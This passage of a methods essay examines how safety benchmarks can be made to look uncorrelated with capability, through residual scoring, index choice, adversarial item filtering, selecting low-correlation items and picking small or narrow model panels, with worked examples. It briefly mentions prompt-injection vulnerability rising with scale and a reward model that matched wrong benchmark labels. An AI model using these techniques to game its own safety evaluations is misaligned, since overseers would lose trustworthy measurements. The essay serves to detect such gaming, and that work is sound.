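$$T = 0.6C + 0.8U, \qquad S = T + 0.5E$$

This is a good benchmark, with a correlation of 1/√1.25, or 0.89, with the target. But its correlation with capability is 0.54, which fails the 40% threshold. Subtracting capability leaves $0.8U + 0.5E$, which lowers the capability correlation to 0 and the correlation with the target to 0.68. The benchmark now meets the decorrelation criterion, but it is a worse measure of the target. Removing all the error as well would raise the correlation with the target only to 0.80, still below the original 0.89, because only *U* would remain.

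An author could reply that safety researchers should focus on *U*, since the capability part will improve anyway. That is a fair reason to publish the residual as a measure of caution, but it does not justify presenting it as a measure of whether agents avoid destructive mistakes.

Safety and capability scores alone cannot show whether subtraction is appropriate. A capability correlation of 0.54 could arise because capability contaminates the benchmark or because it is part of the property being measured, and the scores would look the same in both cases. The justification has to come from what the property is and how the benchmark tests it. On AgentHarm, for example, an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe, so incompetence raises the score. There is a good case for removing that effect, but MMLU and GPQA are poorly suited to this because they do not test how well an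 agent completes tasks with software tools.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they study metacognition, people's ability to judge their own performance. They commonly hold task performance equal, by adjusting task difficulty or by statistical control, so that differences in performance do not distort the comparison. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues that controlling for a variable merely because it correlates with the effect of interest may introduce bias as easily as remove it. The decorrelation criterion makes that mistake likely because it bases subtraction on a high correlation alone. In some areas an author can avoid subtraction, for instance by using a calibration metric that already separates confidence from accuracy.

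### How a less safe model can rank first

Residual scores also change what a leaderboard ranks. Suppose the safety score is the percentage of harmful requests a model handles safely, and the line fitted across a panel of models is $\hat{S} = 30 + 0.6C$.

| Model | Capability | Predicted safety | Actual safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 54 | 62 | +8 |
| B | 90 | 84 | 82 | −2 |
| A, with capability understated | 30 | 48 | 62 | +14 |

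Model A mishandles 38% of requests and Model B mishandles 18%, but A ranks first on residuals. The ranking may help someone compare training methods, since A's developer got more safety than usual out of a weak model, but it would mislead someone deciding which model to deploy.

The last row of the table shows the effect of underestimating capability. If A's capability score comes out at 30 instead of 40, its predicted safety falls by 6 points and its residual rises by 6, with no change in how it handles any request. This could happen by accident if the capability tests require an answer format that A handles poorly. A developer could also cause it deliberately by running the tests with a weak prompt or too little time to reason. Unlike an ordinary leaderboard, a residual ranking gives developers a reason to want low capability scores.

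### Effective robustness in image classification

Researchers in computer vision have used residual scores for years. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to find which were robust, meaning that they stayed accurate on photographs gathered in other ways. Accuracy on the new photographs mostly followed accuracy on the standard test. For ImageNetV2, a fresh test set built by the original procedure, a fitted line accounted for almost all the variation among ordinary models.

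To separate robustness from accuracy, they defined *effective robustness* as a classifier's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that its standard score predicts:

$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - g\big(\text{acc}_{\text{std}}(f)\big)$$

Taori and colleagues fitted the function *g* as a line after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, using only models without special robustness training. This makes their measure more informative than residuals computed across a whole safety panel, because a model with such training can fall anywhere relative to a line determined by other models. They also cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap between the two. There is no comparable reference for how safe a model of a given capability should be.

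They did not think effective robustness was enough on its own, since a training method could raise it while making a model less accurate on both tests. They therefore added *relative robustness*, which compares a model *f′* that received the special training with the same model *f* without it:

$$\text{RR}(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

Taori and colleagues used sets of similar video frames to test some models that had trained on images altered to fool them. On one such test, the models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points, but the relative robustness of those with a standard architecture, ResNet-50, averaged −8.5 points. The training had put the models above the line but made them less accurate on the frames. Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful method should improve both measures, and they found few models that did. A safety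 benchmark could likewise report the change in the raw safety score beside the residual, which would reveal when a method gains its residual by making the model less capable.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found something similar within single training runs. They took models already trained on large image collections and trained them further on a specific task. Effective robustness rose until partway through, then declined, vanishing by the end on some tests, while accuracy on both the standard and the shifted tests kept improving. A developer who stopped at the peak would therefore report the best residual but release a less accurate model. The peak still reflected a real difference between models, rather than a statistical artefact, since models near it correctly classified about 10% of the examples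 that every other model got wrong.

The choice of baseline test can reverse the conclusion. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the baseline was accuracy on a YFCC test. Each group did relatively badly on the baseline test that did not match its training, so the line predicted lower scores for that group and its residuals rose. Understating Model A's capability has the same effect.

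Shi and colleagues responded by predicting shifted accuracy from both baseline tests at once. With CIFAR-10, another image dataset, as the only baseline, ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points on one shifted test. With both baselines, this fell to 0.56. The new method also reduced the apparent advantage of CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images and known for its robustness. A safety benchmark author faces the same risk when some models in a panel specialise in code and the capability index consists mostly of general knowledge questions.

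*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) shows another way the method can fail. Ponnock trained image models to copy another model's attention maps, which record the parts of an image that the model draws on, and defined effective robustness as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy. Across fifteen runs, this ratio had a correlation of 0.978 with training length. When Ponnock instead used residuals from the line that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on which models supplied the baseline. Longer training had raised shifted accuracy, but by less than the line predicted.

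Changing the formula also reversed the sign of the gap between copying and ordinary fine-tuning in two of three pairs of runs. Ponnock treats this as a sensitivity check because the 24 baseline models covered a narrow range of accuracy. The main conclusions rest on models of equal or nearly equal accuracy, which both formulas put in the same order. Safety researchers could likewise compare models of equal capability, which requires no fitted line but does require a good measure of capability.

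*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested 15 image models on recognising white blood cells. Every model scored between 0.98 and 0.997 out of 1 on the original dataset. On images from other laboratories and scanners, scores fell by 34% to 72% and the ranking changed. Sharma and Tapadiva judged the effective robustness residuals uninformative, because the baseline scores were too close together to determine a line and the residuals mostly reproduced the ranking on the new images. For the same reason, subtracting a capability index built from tests that current models have nearly mastered would leave the safety ranking much as it was, and the benchmark's author could still report a correlation of zero.

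### Choosing the capability index

An author who reports a plain capability correlation can also lower it by choosing a favourable capability index. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, balanced accuracy on R-Judge (the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records) correlated at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA, using the same models and safety scores. An author who tried both and reported only GPQA would make the benchmark look much less tied to capability.

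How the author obtains the capability scores also matters. The audit's researchers first used figures published by the models' providers, then measured every model themselves under one protocol. In their exploratory principal component analysis, MMLU's loading, which indicates how closely a test follows the component, rose from 0.42 with the providers' figures to 0.74 with the researchers' measurements. Differences between providers' testing methods had probably added noise to the published figures, which would also weaken the index's correlation with safety.

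An index of general knowledge misses much of an agent's ability to complete tasks. The audit's index correlated at 0.60 with success on τ²-bench, which tests whether agents complete customer service tasks, so the two shared only about 36% of their variance. Suppose a safety benchmark correlates at 0.80 with the ability to complete tasks, and the knowledge index accounts for 36% of the variance in that ability. After subtracting the index, the safety score would still correlate at 0.58 with the ability. This figure is rough because noise in the index or τ²-bench would make their overlap look smaller than it is.

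For image models, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability index, so the result depends on a single test. Training compute, their second index for language models, is misleading when the models being compared were released over several years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year, though its estimates for individual model families range from no reduction to fiftyfold. Compute therefore understates the capability of newer models relative to older ones. If safety scores rise with capability, subtracting compute will give newer models higher residuals even if their developers have done nothing extra for safety.

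Ho and colleagues offer a broader index, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure of AI progress. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model *m* has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The method can place models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, so it is useful for panels with missing results.

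The index still depends on which benchmarks go into it. When Ho and colleagues refitted it to 100 random selections of benchmarks, the estimated rate of progress had a median of 0.54 units a year and a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64. That is reassuring for the overall trend, but it does not show how much individual models' scores moved, which matters for a residual score. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty effectively doubles its weight. An author could shift the index that way without adding information.

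They also acknowledge that no single number fully describes capability. Greg Burnham analyzed essentially the same data and found a second component, which Burnham called "Claudiness" because the profile it describes, strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, is common among Anthropic's Claude models. An index weighted toward mathematics and vision would understate the capability of such models and, where safety rises with capability, inflate their residual safety scores. An index weighted toward coding would do the reverse. Committing to an index before seeing the safety results would stop an author from using those results to choose between them, but the chosen index could still be a poor one.

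Extending Shi and colleagues' method to many indices at once is risky on a small panel. Their CIFAR comparison had 148 models and two baseline tests. If an author used all twelve of Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks as separate predictors in one regression across 26 chat models, the regression would remove about 48% of the safety score's variance on average, even if the score were unrelated to the benchmarks. The residuals would then have exactly zero correlation with all twelve benchmarks, but the author would have discarded about half of whatever the score measured.

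## Selecting hard or unusual test items

An author can change which items a benchmark includes instead of adjusting its scores afterward. In *adversarial filtering*, the author keeps only the items that chosen models fail. The author can also calculate how strongly results on each item correlate with capability and keep the least correlated items. Both methods can lower the benchmark's correlation with capability, and both tend to select questions with wrong answer keys.

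### Adversarial filtering step by step

In the simplest version, an author runs a model on a large pool of items and discards everything it gets right. AFLite, the algorithm behind the commonsense test Winogrande, is more elaborate. It discards items whose answers are easy to predict from a model's internal representations. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted AFLite to filter test data only. Their version works as follows:

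1. Train the filter model briefly on part of the training data, and record its internal representation of every training and test item.
2. Train many simple classifiers to predict answers from these representations, giving each a different random subset of the training items.
3. For each item, calculate the share of classifiers that predict the answer correctly.
4. Remove the items whose share reaches a set threshold.
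5. Repeat with the remaining items until a round finds too few easy training items to continue.

The classifiers are not trained on the test items, so the test answers cannot influence the classifiers. Phang and colleagues used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter, on four datasets. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining items. In most cases, the first round of filtering removed more than half of the test items.

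The filtered tests were much harder. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. With strong filters, scores on MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI, were between about 35% and 45%.

When all models score near zero, their scores can differ only slightly, so much of the ranking is due to chance. If the best model passes 10 of 200 items and the worst passes none, one or two lucky answers can move a model several places.

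Phang and colleagues found that model rankings changed with the choice of filter on all four datasets, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. On two commonsense datasets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering. Adversarial filtering therefore does not reliably remove a correlation with capability. It probably removes the correlation most effectively when it pushes every model close to chance accuracy.

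### Why filter models lose the most

If an author keeps only the items that a model fails, that model scores zero on the new test, however capable it is. Related models also score poorly because they make many of the same mistakes. Suppose a filter model answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly and the author keeps the other 200. A sibling model also scores 80% on the full set, but 150 of its 200 mistakes are the same as the filter's, so it scores 25% on the new test. An unrelated model that scores 60% on the full set, and whose mistakes are independent of the filter's, still scores about 60% on the new test and so ranks far above the stronger sibling.

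Filtering items this way can considerably lower a test's correlation with capability. Suppose 26 models rank in exactly the same order on capability and on the original test. If the author filters with the three most capable models and they drop to the bottom while the others keep their order, the Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.39, just below the 40% threshold under which Ren and colleagues count a correlation as low. The new test could still be perfectly reliable, because similarity to the filter models is a repeatable trait, like a habit of refusing.

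Phang and colleagues observed this penalty even though AFLite does not require the filter model to fail each item. When they tested a model on items filtered with the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. They saw signs of the same effect in ANLI, for which people wrote items to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds written to fool it.

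They still consider adversarial test construction viable, but advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the models used to build it. A reader of a safety benchmark can apply this advice by recalculating the capability correlation without the filter models and models closely related to them.

### Correlations that came back

Filtering test items against one generation of models may not keep scores uncorrelated with capability in the next. The table shows capability correlations that Ren and colleagues measured in 2024.

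| Benchmark | How its makers obtained the items | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | People wrote items to fool BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong | 97.9% |
| AdvGLUE | GLUE language items altered to fool BERT and RoBERTa | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | GLUE items altered to fool three early chat models | 45.8% |
| GLUE, the same tasks | Ordinary items | 61.7% |

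For ImageNet-A, the figure is the correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Models of 2024 were much stronger than BERT or ResNet-50 and did not share all their weaknesses. The items were probably just difficult for the newer models, and more capable models do better on difficult items. HellaSwag and Winogrande were built with adversarial filtering, yet both are now among the twelve tests from which Ren and colleagues compute the capability score itself.

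Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have captured something distinct in earlier models, but they did not measure the correlations on those models. The suggestion fits what Phang and colleagues saw in 2021, when most models scored at chance on ANLI's later rounds and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. With most models at chance, scores could hardly track capability across a whole panel.

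Ren and colleagues conclude from the GLUE comparison that the alterations did not meaningfully separate the tests from capability. This is convincing for AdvGLUE, which correlates with capability slightly more than the ordinary tasks. But the correlation for AdvGLUE++ is 16 points lower, and the models attacked to create it were closer in age to those in the panel. With 26 models, the difference could be due to chance or to a temporary effect of filtering items with recent models.

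### TruthfulQA's change of direction

Small models at first scored higher than large ones on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but large models later scored higher. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on GPT-3-175B, the largest version of GPT-3. They dropped any question the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on the model, so just over half of the 817 questions were filtered.

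In Lin and colleagues' first results, larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues attributed this to larger models being better at imitating human writing, including popular falsehoods. But their filter could also have selected questions that exploited peculiarities of GPT-3.

TruthfulQA tested whether filtering its questions against GPT-3 had caused larger models to score worse. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although the questions had not been filtered against it. When one to three words were changed to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Rephrasing the original questions had little effect on scores. This is good evidence that filtering did not create the whole trend, although GPT-Neo/J resembled GPT-3 closely enough to share some weaknesses.

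The scoring rule may also have helped the small models, because it counted answers such as "No comment" as truthful. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to be wrong. That cannot be the full explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, although no model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

By 2024, the multiple-choice version had a capability correlation of 81.2% among chat models and 69.7% among base models, so tuning for conversation cannot explain all of the reversal. An author could have honestly reported a negative correlation in 2021, but that figure would have poorly predicted how scores on the same questions correlate with capability now.

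On other tests, too, the trend with model size has reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of eleven such tasks, performance improved again in sufficiently large models. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on all the inverse-scaling tasks. If a panel includes models on both sides of the bottom of the U, the correlation between capability and score can be close to zero even though performance depends heavily on capability.

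Some negative trends may last longer. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), vulnerability to prompt injection is likely to keep getting worse with scale, meaning that larger models would more often obey instructions planted in the text they are processing. However, performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize's prompt injection task improved with scale before it declined.

### Hard items and wrong labels

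A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because the answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often filters select items with wrong keys, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have since relabelled. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of the photographs. They were wrong for 28% of the photographs that one ResNet-50 classifier got wrong, and for 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong.

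The reason is simple arithmetic. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, *c* the share of wrongly labelled items that survive the filter, and *f* the share of all items that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

The share of wrongly labelled items rises whenever they survive more often than correctly labelled ones. Guo's figures imply that about one in five mislabelled photographs survived all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than one in fifty correctly labelled ones. Someone looking for hard items would want correctly labelled photographs of a single object that every model had failed to recognise, but these made up only 11% of the survivors.

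A person who labelled a sample of ImageNet-A without seeing any model's output found 10% of its labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. But when Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's model filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. ImageNet-A also used a manual selection of clear, single-object photographs after the filter, and this probably removed many of the errors.

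Wrong labels don't always change a ranking much. Half of ImageNet-Hard, another filtered test, came from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of the photographs in that half had no correct answer in the key. Correcting the labels moved models in the top ten by at most two places. If every model fails a mislabelled item, the item lowers all their scores equally. Mislabelled items affect the capability correlation only when some models match the wrong labels more often than others.

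Filters for language tests also pick out disputed items. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and Phang and colleagues found that stronger filter models left items on which those people agreed less. Such items may be ambiguous or mislabelled, or they may simply be difficult.

The problem is likely to be worst on tests that current models answer almost perfectly. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), the percentage of flawed questions in the arithmetic test GSM8K and three other datasets is higher than the error rates reported for leading models. A benchmark author who kept only the questions that models still get wrong on such a test would probably keep many flawed ones.

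Relabelling can leave a test that is sound and still hard. Guo took the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified and kept the 444 that showed only the labelled object according to two independent relabellings. Another 36 models averaged 22% before this check and 44% after it.

### Keeping the items that follow capability least

The other way to select items starts with a statistic that test designers have long used to find bad questions. The *item-total correlation* is the correlation, across models, between success on one item and the score on the whole test. If $X_j$ is 1 for a model that passes item *j* and 0 for one that fails it, and *S* is the model's total score, then

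$$r_j = \frac{\text{cov}(X_j, S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_S}$$

A common variant leaves item *j* out of the total, so that the item does not correlate with itself. An author who wants a low capability correlation would replace *S* with the capability score *C*. If the test's scores already follow capability closely, selecting by either statistic will give mostly the same items.

Selection works because a test's covariance with capability is the sum of its items' covariances:

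$$\text{cov}(S,C) = \sum_j \text{cov}(X_j, C)$$

Removing the items with the largest covariances lowers the sum, and items with negative covariances cancel part of what is left. This could improve a safety test if the remaining items depend more on the target property, but faulty items also have low or negative correlations.

If a multiple-choice question has the wrong answer in its key, a strong model loses the point for answering correctly, while a weak model sometimes gains it by mistake. On ambiguous questions, success may depend on which reading a model happens to choose. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) adds two more problems, faulty grading and items that test something outside the intended property.

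In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used statistics of this kind to look for faults in nine benchmarks. They show that if a single trait determines results and the total score captures it fully, every item-total correlation should be positive. For the main review, they used a related statistic, an item's average correlation with the other items. Experts then inspected the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. For comparison, an earlier revision of GSM8K marked 88 of 997 questions, or about 9%, as invalid.

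One of the nine was AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. A flagged prompt was a request, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", with "bird" meaning a woman. The prompt tests whether a model will write a harmful stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better, so keeping the item would help lower the capability correlation.

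Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, provide more evidence from 114 models and seven benchmarks of facts, reasoning and preferences. They ranked nearly 20,000 items by their correlation with the rest of the test. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 98% of the 100 lowest-ranked items had wrong answer keys, as did 88% of the lowest 200. A language model made these judgements based on the assessments of several strong models, so some may be wrong. But the pattern is strong, and the ranking uses the statistic that a benchmark author would use to find items unrelated to capability.

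Unlike selecting hard or unusual items, selecting informative ones can reduce the number of mislabelled items in a test. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a method that picks the most informative items for each model. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, this method selected an average of 0.01 mislabelled items per test, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

### A worked example

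A hypothetical test has 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key. Its author keeps the 100 questions with the lowest capability correlations on a chosen panel of models. Of these, 40 are wrongly keyed, and the other 60 are sound questions on which the panel's strong and weak models did equally well by chance. With π = 0.05, *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, Guo's formula gives the share of wrong keys in the new test as 40%, up from 5%.

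In this example, a strong model gives the true answer to 90% of questions and a weak model to 40%. Each model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three other options, so on a question with a wrong answer key, the strong model matches the key about 3% of the time and the weak model 20%. In the original panel, both types of model happened to score 65% on the 60 lucky questions.

| Test | Strong model | Weak model | Strong model's lead |
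|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 86% | 39% | 47 points |
| 100 kept questions, original panel | 40% | 47% | −7 points |
| 100 kept questions, new models | 55% | 32% | 23 points |

The author can report that capable models do slightly worse on the new test, even though every question measures only knowledge. When new models take the test, luck no longer affects the results on the 60 sound questions, and the strong model leads again. Its lead is half what it was on the full test because the questions with wrong answer keys still lower its score.

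Checking whether scores on the kept questions correlate with one another might not reveal wrong answer keys. Weak models match the wrong keys more often than strong ones do, so scores on the wrongly keyed questions correlate positively. A model that had learned the wrong keys in training would score especially well on these questions. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for its peers. They could not tell whether its training data had included the benchmark's answers or its developers had optimised for that kind of test.

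### How item statistics shrink on new models

A panel of models gives only a rough estimate of an item's correlation with capability. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.18. If the items' true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.15, only about 41% of the variance in the measured correlations comes from true differences between items, since 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.18²) = 0.41. Items whose measured correlations are 0.30 below average on the original panel will be only about 0.12 below average on a new one.

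A safety study has measured a similar effect. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the chance that model *m* passes item *j* as

$$P_{mj} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability on that benchmark, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. They randomly split the models into two halves, used one half to choose the 25 most discriminating items, and re-estimated those items with the other half.

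On average over ten splits, the chosen items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests. When the researchers added statistical priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, the items kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

The 28% and 38% figures probably exaggerate the shrinkage that an author selecting on correlations would face. Without priors, an item that perfectly separates a small group of models has no finite best estimate of discrimination, whereas a correlation cannot go below −1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also chose the items with the highest discrimination, while an author gaming the criterion would choose those with the lowest correlations. But selecting extreme values at either end of the scale favors items that got there partly by chance. The halves in Fonseca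 Rivera and colleagues' study were also larger than the panels in most of the studies above, and item statistics are less certain with smaller panels.

### When a low item correlation is legitimate

A benchmark author can fairly object that a safety test should contain items whose scores do not correlate with capability. Truong and colleagues prove their theorem for tests of a single trait, but they also analyse tests of several traits, where a sound item can correlate negatively with others. For instance, a test might mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, and a model that refuses readily would do well only on the harmful ones.

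Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this pattern between whole benchmarks. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, correlated negatively with HarmBench and another refusal test (−0.67 to −0.77). Merging the three and deleting every item that disagreed with the majority could remove the items that detect excessive refusal. A benchmark author therefore has a good reason to keep such items, even if the items also lower the correlation with capability.

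The statistics cannot distinguish these items from ones with bad answer keys, so someone has to read them. A subject expert can check the key, the wording and how the grader marked real answers. The expert should also be able to explain why a more capable model would do no better on each item. Truong and colleagues caution that statistical anomalies and human judgements of validity do not always match. They needed a native speaker to interpret their Thai exam questions, and that speaker noticed cultural assumptions and ambiguities that other reviewers would probably have missed.

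An author needs both expert review and tests on new models, because expert review cannot tell which sound items looked unrelated to capability by chance, and new models cannot show that an answer key is right. The new models should come from different developers where possible, since close relatives of the original panel are likely to produce the same chance results. For finding faulty items, Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, more than twice as many as the 26 chat models Ren and colleagues used.

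## Choosing which models enter the correlation

An author can lower a benchmark's capability correlation without changing any test item or score, because the correlation also depends on which models are tested. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* raised this concern about authors who pick more models with safety interventions. An author can also test models of similar capability, or so few models that chance largely decides the result. Any of this can happen by accident, since authors often test whichever models are convenient.

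### Mixing models with different safety training

Recent models tend to be more capable and have probably also had more safety work, so capability and safety work may rise together whatever a benchmark measures, as the commenter pointed out. Future training could change the pattern again. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their newest models, the correlation between capability and scores on tests such as WMDP, which was strongly negative in 2024, would become positive.

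One of the *Safetywashing* researchers replied with an idea from an earlier draft of the paper, the *model class*, which is the mix of techniques used to train a model. These techniques include learning from human feedback, training against attacks, and unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge. The researcher thought the correlations made most sense among models of the same class, or even the same family.

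The variance model shows what can go wrong when classes are mixed. Suppose half the models in the panel have had safety training that adds two standard deviations to their scores on the original benchmark, which correlates at 0.80 with capability. In the first and last rows below, the two halves differ in average capability by one standard deviation.

| Models with the safety training | Correlation across the panel | Correlation within each half |
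|---|---|---|
| Mostly the less capable | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| A random half | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mostly the more capable | 0.78 | 0.76 |

An author who adds small models with heavy safety training to a panel of large models with little safety training will get something like the first row. Calculating the correlation separately for each group exposes the problem, because more capable models still score higher among those with the same training.

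The author could fairly reply that the training made the models safer and that a good benchmark should register it. That would be evidence for the benchmark, but only about how scores respond to safety training. A developer could still raise the score by building a more capable model without changing the safety training.

Correlations have usually differed only modestly between broad classes of models. Ren and colleagues analysed base and chat models separately and found almost the same correlation for sycophancy in both groups (−65.6% and −66.8%). For MT-Bench, the correlation was 64.2% among base models and 78.7% among chat models. The researcher on the forum described such differences as smaller and less consistent than expected. An exception is cyberattack refusals in CybersecEval2, where the correlation went from −19.6% to 40.4%. Chat models also vary among themselves, since their developers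 train them for safety in different ways. Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing correlations regularly as new training techniques are adopted.

### Testing models of similar capability

If the models in a panel differ little in capability, capability cannot account for much of the difference in their safety scores. This lowers the correlation, an effect called *range restriction*.

On the original benchmark, capability contributes 0.64 of the variance in scores and everything else contributes 0.36. Suppose an author picks models whose capability has only 30% of the usual standard deviation. Variance goes with the square of the standard deviation, so capability now contributes 0.64 × 0.09, or about 0.058, while the rest still contributes 0.36. The correlation is the square root of capability's share:

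$$\sqrt{\frac{0.058}{0.058+0.36}} = 0.37$$

In general, if *r* is the correlation over the full range of models and *u* is the panel's standard deviation of capability as a fraction of the full one, the restricted correlation is

$$r_u = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{u^2r^2+1-r^2}}$$

| Correlation over the full range | With half the spread | With 30% of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
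| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

A spread of 30% is easy to reach. Ren and colleagues' published capability scores for 26 chat models have a standard deviation of 3.03. The scores of the seven most capable, from Mixtral 8x22B down to the largest Qwen1.5 model, have a standard deviation of 0.93, or 31% of that. The formula predicts that TruthfulQA's correlation would fall from 81.2% to about 39% on those seven, just under the 40% line.

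The twelve chat models in the middle of the same list, from Gemma-1.1 7B up to Yi 34B, have 32% of the full spread. But most readers would probably call them a varied panel, because they come from seven developers and range from 6 to 72 billion parameters. For a benchmark with a correlation of 0.80 across all 26 models, the expected correlation on these twelve is about 0.39.

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on dozens of benchmarks. They compared sets of models ranked next to each other with random sets of the same size. Benchmarks agreed less about the neighbouring models, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. They also found that two benchmarks can agree well over a wide range of models but poorly about the few at the top.

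Perlitz and colleagues advise against fixed thresholds, partly because even ordinary capability tests correlate weakly on a narrow panel of models. Two tests that correlate at 0.675, the average among the capability benchmarks of Ren and colleagues, would correlate at only about 0.16 on a panel with 30% of the spread in capability. Each would have a correlation of about 0.40 with capability itself. A mathematics or reading test might therefore do roughly as well as a safety benchmark that gets under the 40% line on such a panel. Perlitz and colleagues suggest comparing a benchmark's correlation with the correlations that other benchmarks have with the same reference, which works here if all of them are run on the same models.

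A reader can also try to undo the restriction if the author publishes the panel's capability scores. Replacing *u* with 1/*u* in the formula turns 0.37 back into 0.80. This assumes that the models the author left out follow the same straight line, with the same scatter around it. The original correlation must also be reasonably precise. With seven models, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval from about −0.53 to 0.88, which is too wide for the correction to be much use.

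### Small panels and repeated tries

Fisher's approximation is the usual way to calculate such intervals. It replaces a correlation *r* with

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which varies from sample to sample in a roughly bell-shaped way, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for *n* models. Suppose a benchmark's true capability correlation is 0.60, so that *z* is 0.69. The 40% line corresponds to a *z* of 0.42. With seven models the standard error is 0.5, so the line lies only 0.54 standard errors below the true value, and about 30% of seven-model panels will fall under it.

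An author who tries five independent panels of seven models has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one correlation below 0.40.

| Models in the panel | Range of 95% of results | Chance of a result below 0.40 | Chance that at least one of five is below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.28 to 0.93 | 30% | 83% |
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 | 21% | 69% |
| 26 | 0.28 to 0.80 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 3% | 15% |

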